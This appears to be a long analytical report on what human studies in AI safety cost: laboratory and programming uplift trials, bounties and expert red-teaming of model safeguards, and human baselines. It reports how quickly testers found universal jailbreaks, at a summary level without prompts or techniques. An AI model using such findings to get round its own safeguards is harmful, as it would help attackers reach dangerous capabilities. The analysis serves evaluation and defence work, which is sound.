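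Righetti argues that $1.9 million is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, at $2.9 million and that of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million. But a developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, whereas a trial needs new participants. Righetti replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which a benchmark loses much of its value for safety. Developers can still use a beaten benchmark to compare models.

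Dividing $1.9 million by 153 gives about $12,400 per participant, less than a third of the median for pivotal drug trials. It also works out at about $80 for each hour of scheduled laboratory time. These averages are misleading guides to what a larger trial would cost, because they spread the fixed costs over the people who happened to take part. A better approximation is

total cost = F + v × n,

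where F is the fixed cost, v is the cost of adding one person and n is now the total number of participants.

Righetti does not split the total into fixed and per-person costs. If each extra person costs $3,100, about what 156 hours would cost at $20 an hour, the fixed cost is about $1.43 million, or 75% of the total. Detecting a 5-point increase would take about 970 people across both arms. That would cost $12 million at the trial's average cost per person, but about $4.4 million if the fixed cost stays the same and each extra person costs $3,100.

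The true cost would probably be higher than $4.4 million. The laboratory already ran a morning and an afternoon shift, so a trial of 970 people would need either a larger laboratory or seven rounds of eight weeks each. Running seven rounds would mean keeping the staff for at least another year, which would raise some of the costs treated as fixed.

Additional comparisons are fairly cheap under the same assumptions. Another arm of 77 people would add about $240,000, or 13%. Letting the existing AI arm use one more model would cost even less, but researchers cannot easily tell which model helped when people can switch freely between them. A second trial should also be quicker to set up. Righetti, who considers good staff scarcer than money, thinks the team has learned enough to shorten the timeline without reducing rigor.

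### Smaller and shorter studies

Most other uplift studies have been much smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, none with laboratory experience, could make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. Three people with AI and one without finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, four with AI and three without had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for three of the four with AI and two of the three without.

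If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in AI's favour at least as large as the first one about 26% of the time. With five people per arm, a gap would have to be at least four people to be significant, even on a one-sided test. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the control group look more capable than it was.

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistical significance, but they argue that uplift studies should not aim for it. People differ too much in ability and motivation, they write, and it is more useful to record in detail how a model helps or misleads its users. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Such observations need few participants and can help developers design safeguards.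 But they cannot show how many more people would succeed with AI, which decisions about risk often depend on.

The pilot's researchers also recommend tasks that hardly anyone in the control group can finish, since AI cannot add much if most people succeed without it. Active Site's main sequence of tasks met that standard, but its result was uncertain because hardly anyone in the AI group finished either.

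Studies that ask only for written answers are easier to run. In 2024 OpenAI gave 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 among students, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study provides little evidence about current risk.

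Anthropic has run a longer series. In its early trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, with or without access to a version of Claude that lacked safeguards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared seven developers in *Human uplift trials* (2025), which gives a group size of 8 to 10 for one such trial. The comparison lists no uplift trials by the other six companies, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's older study.

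The company's later virology trials had similarly small groups of biologists with PhD-level training. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures per protocol, while ten with the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. It would be odd if the newer model were less helpful. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and one or two unusually weak protocols could also account for much of the difference.

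Other exercises had no group working without AI. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic biological agent, and graders did not think any plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In June 2026 Anthropic had five teams of three attempt a similar task with Mythos 5, and every plan had critical gaps.

Anthropic also paired six PhD-level biologists with AI experts to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three teams had a general microbiologist and three had expertise in plant disease. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

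Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five biologists and Mythos 5.1 in September. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Later that month, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the company's conclusion about new kinds of weapon depends mostly on weaknesses the models showed when experts and non-experts red-teamed them.

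Human studies can be very large when the task is short. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) recruited 76,977 people in the UK for online experiments on whether AI models could change their political opinions. The experiments compared 19 models on 707 issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made a difference of up to 27%.

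| Study | Participants | Time per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 2025 | 153 novices | 156 hours in a laboratory | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | 3 days in a laboratory, with a second attempt if needed | 4 of 5 finished with AI and 3 of 5 without |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Up to 5 hours of written questions | Small gains in accuracy, not significant |
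| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, 2026 | 28 PhD-level biologists | 16 hours of writing | Significantly better protocols than with the internet alone, but none complete |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5, 2026 | 6 PhD-level biologists, each with an AI expert | 16 hours of planning | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialists |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1, 2026 | 5 PhD-level biologists, each with an AI expert | 16 hours of planning | Specialists slightly ahead |
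| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 members of the public | About 9 minutes of conversation | AI changed opinions, by an amount that depended on training and instructions |

The persuasion study's 77,000 conversations, at nine minutes each, take about 11,500 hours, less than half of the 23,900 hours that Active Site scheduled for 153 people. If each person spent 20 minutes on the study, including its survey questions, and earned $20 an hour, payments would total about $510,000, or less than $7 per person. The researchers needed no laboratory or safety training, and they could measure the outcome immediately by asking people how far they agreed with a political statement. A laboratory study cannot measure its outcome as quickly, because cells take days to grow however many people take part.

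## What makes each answer from an uplift study more expensive

Active Site's $1.9 million trial tested models from mid-2025. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so a safety team that wants to answer the same question about current models has to pay for another trial. That trial may need more participants than the first, and they may be harder to find.

### How quickly results expire

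Dividing a study's cost by the time its result stays current gives a cost per month of validity:

cost per month of validity = total cost ÷ months for which the tested models still represent the frontier.

A $1.9 million trial costs about $317,000 for each month its models are at the frontier if they stay there for six months, and about $633,000 if they stay there for three.

Both figures are generous, because they count from the day the models come out, when nobody has a result yet. If researchers start that day and need three months to run the trial and analyse the data, the useful period is shorter:

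| Time the tested models stay at the frontier | Cost per month, counted from release | Cost per month, counted from the result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $158,000 | $211,000 |
| 6 months | $317,000 | $633,000 |
| 3 months | $633,000 | The result is out of date on arrival |

Three months for the whole process would be fast. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025, and the report came out in 2026, at least four months later.

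However, assuming that a model stays at the frontier for only three months may no longer be pessimistic. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Ten weeks later it published an evaluation of Mythos 5.2, which METR considered a substantial step above the previous generation's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. These evaluations covered AI research, and progress there may not carry over to biology. Anthropic found only modest differences between Mythos 5.1 and the later Opus 5.5 on its chemical and biological tests. A biology result therefore becomes outdated when a model is noticeably better at biology, which may not happen with the next release.

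Reassuring results also go out of date sooner than alarming ones. Novices who gain nothing from an old model might still gain a lot from a stronger one, but if the old model already helps them a great deal, later models probably help at least as much, unless developers have added effective safeguards. A developer that wants current evidence that its models give novices little help therefore has to keep paying for new trials.

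A result can go out of date even if the model never changes, because people get better at using it. Paskov and colleagues heard this from several practitioners. One they quote distinguishes between how well people can use AI for a task today and how well they might use the same model after a few years of practice. A trial measures people's current ability, but a decision to release a model often depends on how well they might use it later.

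### When people refuse to work without AI

Software developers have become reluctant to work without AI, which makes it hard to measure how much AI helps them. METR studies developers because AI tools that speed up programming could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. It ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

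METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial. They contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR paid them $50 an hour instead of the $150 it had paid before. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
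| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither later estimate rules out zero effect, but METR's main objection is that the data were biased. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

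If developers hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most, a study can miss most of the benefit. Suppose AI would cut a developer's time by 60% on four tasks and by 5% on six others, an average of 27%. If the developer submits only the six, METR measures 5%. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

METR thought the trial's other problems were less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some produced work of different quality with and without AI. Others ran AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

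METR concluded that the figures were probably a lower bound on the true benefit and only very weak evidence of its size. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives a rough idea of how large the bias might be. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to about 20%. That figure is only illustrative, because nobody has data on the missing tasks, and AI may have helped with them more than with anything in the sample.

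### How much the pay cut mattered

By the second trial, METR had cut the pay and developers were relying more on AI, so its data can't fully separate the two effects. METR thinks participants and tasks were missing mainly because developers expected more of AI, and partly because the pay was lower. It bases this on surveys and conversations. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

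The two causes probably reinforce each other. The task that needs 2 hours with AI and 20 without takes 18 extra hours when AI isn't allowed. For a developer who values an hour of free time at $100, working those extra hours leaves them $900 better off at $150 an hour but $900 worse off at $50 an hour, which is a good reason not to submit the task. If AI saved no time, the developer would have no financial reason to withhold that task in particular. Low pay could still put people off joining, but it can't explain why they withheld the tasks on which AI helps most, unless they already expected AI to help.

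Randomly offering developers either $50 or $150 an hour would show how much of the problem higher pay can solve. Returning to the old rate of $150 would triple the cost of each paid hour, and METR might have to pay even more as AI saves more time. In drug trials, by contrast, going without the drug doesn't usually mean extra work for participants in the control arm.

Asking people how much AI helps them is far cheaper, but their answers are hard to trust. Respondents to METR's (2026) survey said that AI made them 3 times as fast at the median and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The survey and the trial covered different people and measured different things, so both could be right, but METR gives tentative reasons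 to doubt the size of the survey's estimates.

One trial may not settle the question either. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalyses the first trial, assuming that repeat trials would differ from one another as much as trials in medicine and economics do. Under that assumption, a repeat could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long. If so, a reliable answer would require paying for several trials.

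### When the control group uses AI anyway

Some participants in the control group agree to work without AI and then use it. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expects much more cheating than in drug trials, where control patients probably can't get the drug. Participants with AI access can also share what they learned from it with friends in the control group, especially if they share a classroom or laboratory.

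Cheating makes the two groups more alike, so the trial needs more people to detect the same effect. If a fraction a of the AI group and a fraction c of the control group use AI, and it helps both equally, the difference between the groups shrinks to (a − c) times its full size. The required number of participants then grows by a factor of about

1 ÷ (a − c)².

In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use. Even if those four got the full benefit of AI, the trial would need only about 11% more people to make up for it. If 20% of the arm had cheated, the trial would need 56% more people, and if half had cheated, it would need four times as many.

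Active Site blocked AI tools. Practitioners also suggest lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart and offering an amnesty at the end so that people will admit to breaking the rules. These measures add to the cost, but much less than quadrupling the number of participants would.

None of it is practical when people do their ordinary jobs for months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave two months of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not adopted such a tool before. In the group that received it, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group. For data analysis, the figures were 42% and 35%.

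Anthropic was testing the effect of giving researchers access, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the control group also used AI. It would matter in a study of how using AI affects the quality of data cleaning. If use differed by only nine percentage points between the groups, the formula gives about 120 times as many participants as for a trial in which everyone in one group uses AI and nobody in the other does. A later trial would also have fewer non-users to recruit, because regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed doubled from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

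### When the comparison group has better tools

Researchers can avoid these problems by letting everyone use AI and comparing a new model with an older one. But the difference between two models is usually smaller than the difference between a model and no AI. As with the "better than the Beatles" problem in drug development, detecting a smaller difference requires a larger trial.

In the earlier example, a trial needs about 78 people per arm to detect a rise from 6% with only the internet to 21% with a new model. Now suppose that the control group gets last year's model instead and 13.5% of them succeed. The difference halves to 7.5 percentage points, and the trial needs

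7.85 × (0.1168 + 0.1659) ÷ 0.075² ≈ 395 people per arm.

This is about five times as many. Halving the difference accounts for a factor of four, and the rest comes from the control group's higher success rate, which makes the results vary more by chance. With the fixed cost of $1.43 million and $3,100 per participant assumed earlier, the price would rise from $1.9 million to $3.9 million. The delay might be a bigger problem than the price. In a laboratory that can handle about 150 people every eight weeks, the trial would take 48 weeks, and developers would probably have replaced the tested model long before it ended.

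METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a much smaller comparison between models, a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

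This design avoids most of the problems in the second developer trial, because participants don't have to give up AI and can't hold back the tasks that suit it. But each person contributes only one result, since they can't repeat the task afresh with the other model. In the developer trial, each person contributed about 14 tasks on average. The answer also covers only one kind of work, and it went out of date quickly. METR published the pilot on November 30, three weeks after its evaluation of Mythos 5.2.

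The pilot doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Researchers could multiply the gains from each model to the next, but the errors in each comparison would accumulate. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worries about a "boiling frog" problem, in which the baseline keeps moving and nobody notices how far capabilities have risen overall.

A fixed baseline avoids this and can also be much cheaper. Suppose four generations of models each raise the success rate by five points, taking it from 6% to 26%. Detecting the first five-point rise takes about 480 people per arm, and detecting the later ones takes more, but detecting the whole 20-point rise takes only about 49 per arm. The right comparison depends on the decision, and a developer that wants to know whether its new model adds to the risk from models already on the market needs the more expensive comparison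 with those models.

### Experts, teams and stand-ins for attackers

Many safety questions are about people researchers can't recruit, such as terrorists and criminal hackers. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners were at least partly about worst-case misuse. In place of real attackers, researchers use students, professionals or specialists, who may be just as skilled but have different motives and probably give up sooner. Paying them more may make them try harder, but researchers still have to guess how much a real attacker would achieve.

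Other participants are available but expensive. One practitioner studied AI in legal work with law students because the budget didn't cover practising lawyers. Most of the 16 studies recruited whoever was convenient, for example through partner organisations or social media. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. The median was 110, well short of the 790 people in the example above.

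Studying teams instead of individuals requires more participants. A team's members work on the same plan, so each team counts as one result regardless of its size. The trial that needs 78 individuals per arm would need 78 teams per arm, or 468 specialists across both arms with three people per team. Anthropic's June exercise with Mythos 5 had five such teams.

Participants also need some skill with AI. A practitioner from an AI company said a complete beginner would probably gain little from a model, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can test people's skill beforehand, train everyone or balance the groups by experience. Active Site gave participants four hours of training, which may be a poor substitute for months of practice.

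Even with suitable participants, a trial can test only one of the routes an attacker might take. A null result on that route doesn't rule out uplift on the others, so a developer worried about three routes might need three trials.

The model may also change before a long trial ends. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, though its name was the same, and the earlier version was no longer available. If such a change reaches all participants at once, researchers can still measure the effect of access over the whole period, but to measure the effect of one fixed model, they might have to discard all data collected after the change. If it reaches participants at different times, the comparison itself may be unreliable. Keeping a fixed version available until the study ends would prevent this and cost researchers little, but it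 requires the developer's cooperation.

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Their account may therefore miss ways developers already deal with these problems internally, where they control the model and can keep old versions.

### What could make studies cheaper

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that organisations could save money by sharing a library of tasks, with "huge economies of scale". If this halved Active Site's assumed fixed cost, another trial of the same size would cost about $1.2 million, or 37% less. But if results also went out of date in three months instead of six, the cost per month of validity would still rise from $317,000 to about $396,000.

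To reuse a study's methods, other teams need to know exactly what its researchers did. One practitioner complained that companies' model reports often leave out whether participants had a day or a week for the task. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks and add preliminary guidance for uplift studies. They suggest that an independent body could check any details too dangerous to publish.

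Practice should also help, since ten of the 16 practitioners had worked on only one uplift study.

AI could take over some of the researchers' own work. In Anthropic's trial, social scientists with free access to Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group after six months, but they hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months may be too short to see finished papers. For a laboratory trial, AI could probably help most with the year of preparation and the analysis.

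A more radical way to save money is to drop the control group. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of software tasks, with an estimate of how long each would have taken an engineer without AI in 2022. Whenever a new model came out, engineers would do the tasks with the latest tools. Fifty tasks averaging an hour each would cost about $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as cybersecurity. Even with three experts on every task, the $300,000 total would be less than a sixth of the cost of Active Site's trial.

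The method's weak point is its reliance on estimates of how long tasks would take without AI. TFD reports that the developers in METR's second trial predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest without AI. But people can rank tasks correctly and still overestimate how long they all take, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. The method also suits software much better than laboratory work, where few people could say whether a novice would succeed, or how long it would take.

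Better models could make some trials smaller. If a new model raised the laboratory success rate from 6% to 36%, about 25 people per arm would be enough to detect the difference, although the approximation is rough for groups that small. In Anthropic's virology trial, 18 biologists were enough to show a significant difference between protocols written with Mythos Preview and those written with the internet alone. A laboratory trial of 50 people would still cost about $1.6 million under the earlier assumptions about fixed costs, but all 50 could fit into a single eight-week round, and a finding of large uplift would probably remain useful when the next model came out.

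## The cost of human red-teaming

Red-teaming tests how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat, which uplift trials don't show. A developer has skilled people search for ways around the safeguards. It can pay them by the hour or offer a bounty, which goes only to those who find something.

The testers look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A narrow jailbreak works on one or a few tasks, while a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous requests in a field such as biology, so an attacker who has one doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each request.

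### How many hours assurance takes

If testers find r serious weaknesses per hour, each one takes 1/r hours to find on average. At $100 an hour, finding one costs $1,000 if it takes 10 hours and $100,000 if it takes 1,000 hours.

Red-teaming hours without a finding also help to bound the rate of findings. If findings arrive at random at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T hours without a finding, the 95% upper bound on r is therefore about 3/T. For example, 300 hours without a finding are good evidence that a finding takes at least 100 hours on average.

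| What the developer wants to show | Clean hours needed | Cost at $100 an hour | Time for ten testers working 30 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding takes at least 10 hours | 30 | $3,000 | Less than a day |
| A finding takes at least 100 hours | 300 | $30,000 | 1 week |
| A finding takes at least 1,000 hours | 3,000 | $300,000 | 10 weeks |

A developer that makes its safeguards ten times harder to defeat needs ten times as many hours to prove it.

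The table understates the expected hours, because testers may find something before the clean hours are up. If the developer then fixes the weakness and restarts the count, and the fix leaves r unchanged, the expected total is (e^(rT) − 1)/r hours. For the last row, if the true average is 10,000 hours per finding, the developer should expect to pay for about 3,500 hours. If the average is 2,000 hours, which is still twice as good as required, the expected total is about 7,000.

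The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful because testers differ greatly in skill. If amateurs find no failures in 1,000 hours, that is weak evidence about what an expert could find in a week.

### What bounties pay for

In February 2025, Anthropic challenged the public to get past an early version of its safeguards against help with chemical weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), only four of 339 testers got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. HackerOne, which hosted the challenge, puts the total for all testers at about 3,700 hours in its *AI Red Teaming Solution Brief*. That is 925 hours per success, about 18 times the average for the four who succeeded, so a developer could budget for only 50 hours if it knew in advance which testers would succeed.

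Anthropic later offered bounties of up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak and calculated that this was $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. But testers don't know beforehand whether they will succeed, and at one success per 925 hours, the same bounty averages about $28 an hour. The challenge itself paid less. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000, or about $15 per hour of work by all participants.

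Bounties are a cheap way to buy hours of testing, but they become less attractive to testers as safeguards improve and findings take longer. If a tester makes r findings per hour on average, a developer has to offer a bounty of w/r to keep expected pay at w dollars an hour. At $100 an hour and 925 hours per finding, the bounty is $92,500.

Developers seem to have run into this problem in 2026. OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 in July. Anthropic ran a private bounty for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. After 2,000 submissions and no successes, it switched to paying testers by the hour, whether or not they found anything, because the task was so hard and it wanted to keep them engaged.

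Besides pay, the terms of bounty programmes may deter testers. Adam Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To join their bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a researcher must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings without seeing the grading criteria. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has direct experience of the current terms as well as an interest in better ones.

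In 2026 Anthropic also ran a public bounty on Claude Opus 4.8 with cybersecurity safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. Testers found two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks, and no universal one. By the formula, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak show only that finding one takes at least 333 hours on average. The two narrow jailbreaks suggest a rate of one per 500 hours, though the true rate could be as high as one per 160 hours.

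Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* reports that all the red-teaming before Fable 5's launch totaled thousands of hours, again without a universal jailbreak. If the total was 3,000 hours, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The 2025 challenge attracted 3,700 hours of effort in about a week. If a popular model attracted as much hostile effort each week after release, the bound would allow three or four universal jailbreaks a week.

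The rate also depends on which findings count as serious. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a five-level scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from informational to critical, with each level several times more serious than the last. In September it reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical jailbreaks should be the rarest kind, so ruling them out takes the most hours.

### What experts find

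Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) need far fewer hours than a crowd. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

By the same formula, showing that a model holds out for an average of 10 minutes takes half an hour of clean expert time, and showing an average of 7 hours takes 21 hours. If safeguards became another 40 times harder to defeat, the developer would need about 840 clean hours, or 21 weeks of one expert's full-time work.

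There is no sign yet of such a steady climb. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

Fable 5 probably took longer to jailbreak. AISI's testers got it to answer single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a longer task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete whole tasks. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to longer tasks.

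| Exercise | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 405 invited testers, before the 2025 challenge | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | About 3,700 hours | Four of 339 testers answered all eight questions |
| AISI, two models released six months apart, 2024–2025 | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours | A universal jailbreak of each |
| AISI, as reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.5, 2026 | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak |
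| Anthropic, public bounty, 2026 | About 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| AISI, as quoted by Anthropic, Fable 5, 2026 | A few hours, then about two days | Partial success |

Expert time varies just as much within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm on one model. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort the developer has put into each defence. It found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and the strength of its safeguards.

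The cost of defeating safeguards also differs greatly between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports FAR.AI's estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. A developer can therefore spend very little to learn that its safeguards are weak. Human red-teaming gets expensive for a developer with strong safeguards, which has to pay for a long search in each field it defends well.

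### What automated red-teaming takes over

Automated red-teaming, in which an AI system attacks another model's safeguards, is well suited to testing large numbers of requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. A person who spent five minutes on each request would need about 650 hours to try them all once.

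Automation also lets developers measure progress after every change. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short cybersecurity tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. A bounty that yields two findings in 1,000 hours is too slow to guide engineers' daily work.

Automated systems can find serious weaknesses too. OpenAI says intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which the company used to improve GPT-5.6's defences. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

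Developers can also reuse what red-teamers have already found. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked. Such reuse gives human red-teaming an advantage over uplift trials, which need new participants for each new model. But rerunning old jailbreaks can't show how many unknown ones remain.

### Whether people still find more

The best evidence for human testers comes from outside firms that spent days testing Fable 5's safeguards, mostly as applied to Opus 4.8. One of them, Trajectory Labs, got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. It had developed its approach against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a single task without success.

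Trajectory Labs also spent roughly five days trying to apply AISI's automated technique and made some progress, but found no universal jailbreak. This attempt and AISI's own experience with Fable 5 suggest that automated attacks can require a lot of skilled human labour when the target is new.

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release because Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the jailbreak was minor and that weaker models could produce the same results. Still, Anthropic had not blocked it before launch, despite thousands of hours of testing.

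None of this shows how much people add to automation. Anthropic doesn't say whether Amazon's researchers worked by hand, and AISI combined manual and automated methods. The bounty results aren't a fair comparison either, because participants used a restricted interface that lacked some of the options Anthropic's automated attacker had. A fairer test would hide a set of jailbreaks found by people from an automated system and count how many it rediscovered.

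### Whether automation lowers the bill

Suppose a new set of safeguards has 20 easy weaknesses, each of which takes people 10 hours to find. The developer also wants a final 3,000 hours of human testing in which testers find nothing. Without automation, the developer pays for 3,200 hours of testing, 200 to find the easy weaknesses and 3,000 for assurance. If an automated system finds all 20 weaknesses first, the cost of human testing falls by only about 6%.

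The saving would be much larger if automated testing could replace some of the 3,000 hours. That would require evidence that the automated system finds the kinds of weakness that skilled people do, and the published results don't provide it. For now, automation seems mostly to move people to harder cases, where each finding takes longer.

Repairs are a smaller part of the problem. In 2025 Anthropic could train a new classifier, which screens conversations for dangerous content, in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it could take days. After the Amazon report, a new classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests.

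Counting only testers' pay also omits the cost of the developer's own staff. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. After the suspension, it began setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Even a demanding red-teaming programme can cost less than a laboratory trial. At $520 an hour, the rate Anthropic calculated for its most successful bounty hunters, 3,000 hours would cost $1.56 million, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's trial. A crowd can work through those hours in parallel, as the 2025 challenge showed, but four experts working 30 hours a week would need 25 weeks.

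## The cost of human raters and human baselines

Besides hiring people to attack a model, developers pay people to grade its work and to attempt the same tasks. These attempts provide a human baseline, which developers can reuse until the tasks become too easy for models.

### What a baseline costs

The cost of a baseline for one task is roughly

hours per attempt × hourly wage × number of attempts.

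A single attempt is rarely enough, because one person may be unusually quick or get stuck.

METR relies heavily on baselines because it expresses a model's ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, in a year. If test tasks grow equally fast, and three people attempt each one at $100 an hour, the costs are:

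| Date | Length of task | Three attempts | One attempt, working full-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | $8,100 | Less than a week |
| November 2027 | About 270 hours | About $82,000 | 7 weeks |
| November 2028 | About 2,700 hours | About $820,000 | 16 months |

This is an illustration, not METR's budget. The wage is midway between the $150 and $50 an hour that METR paid developers in its two productivity trials (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

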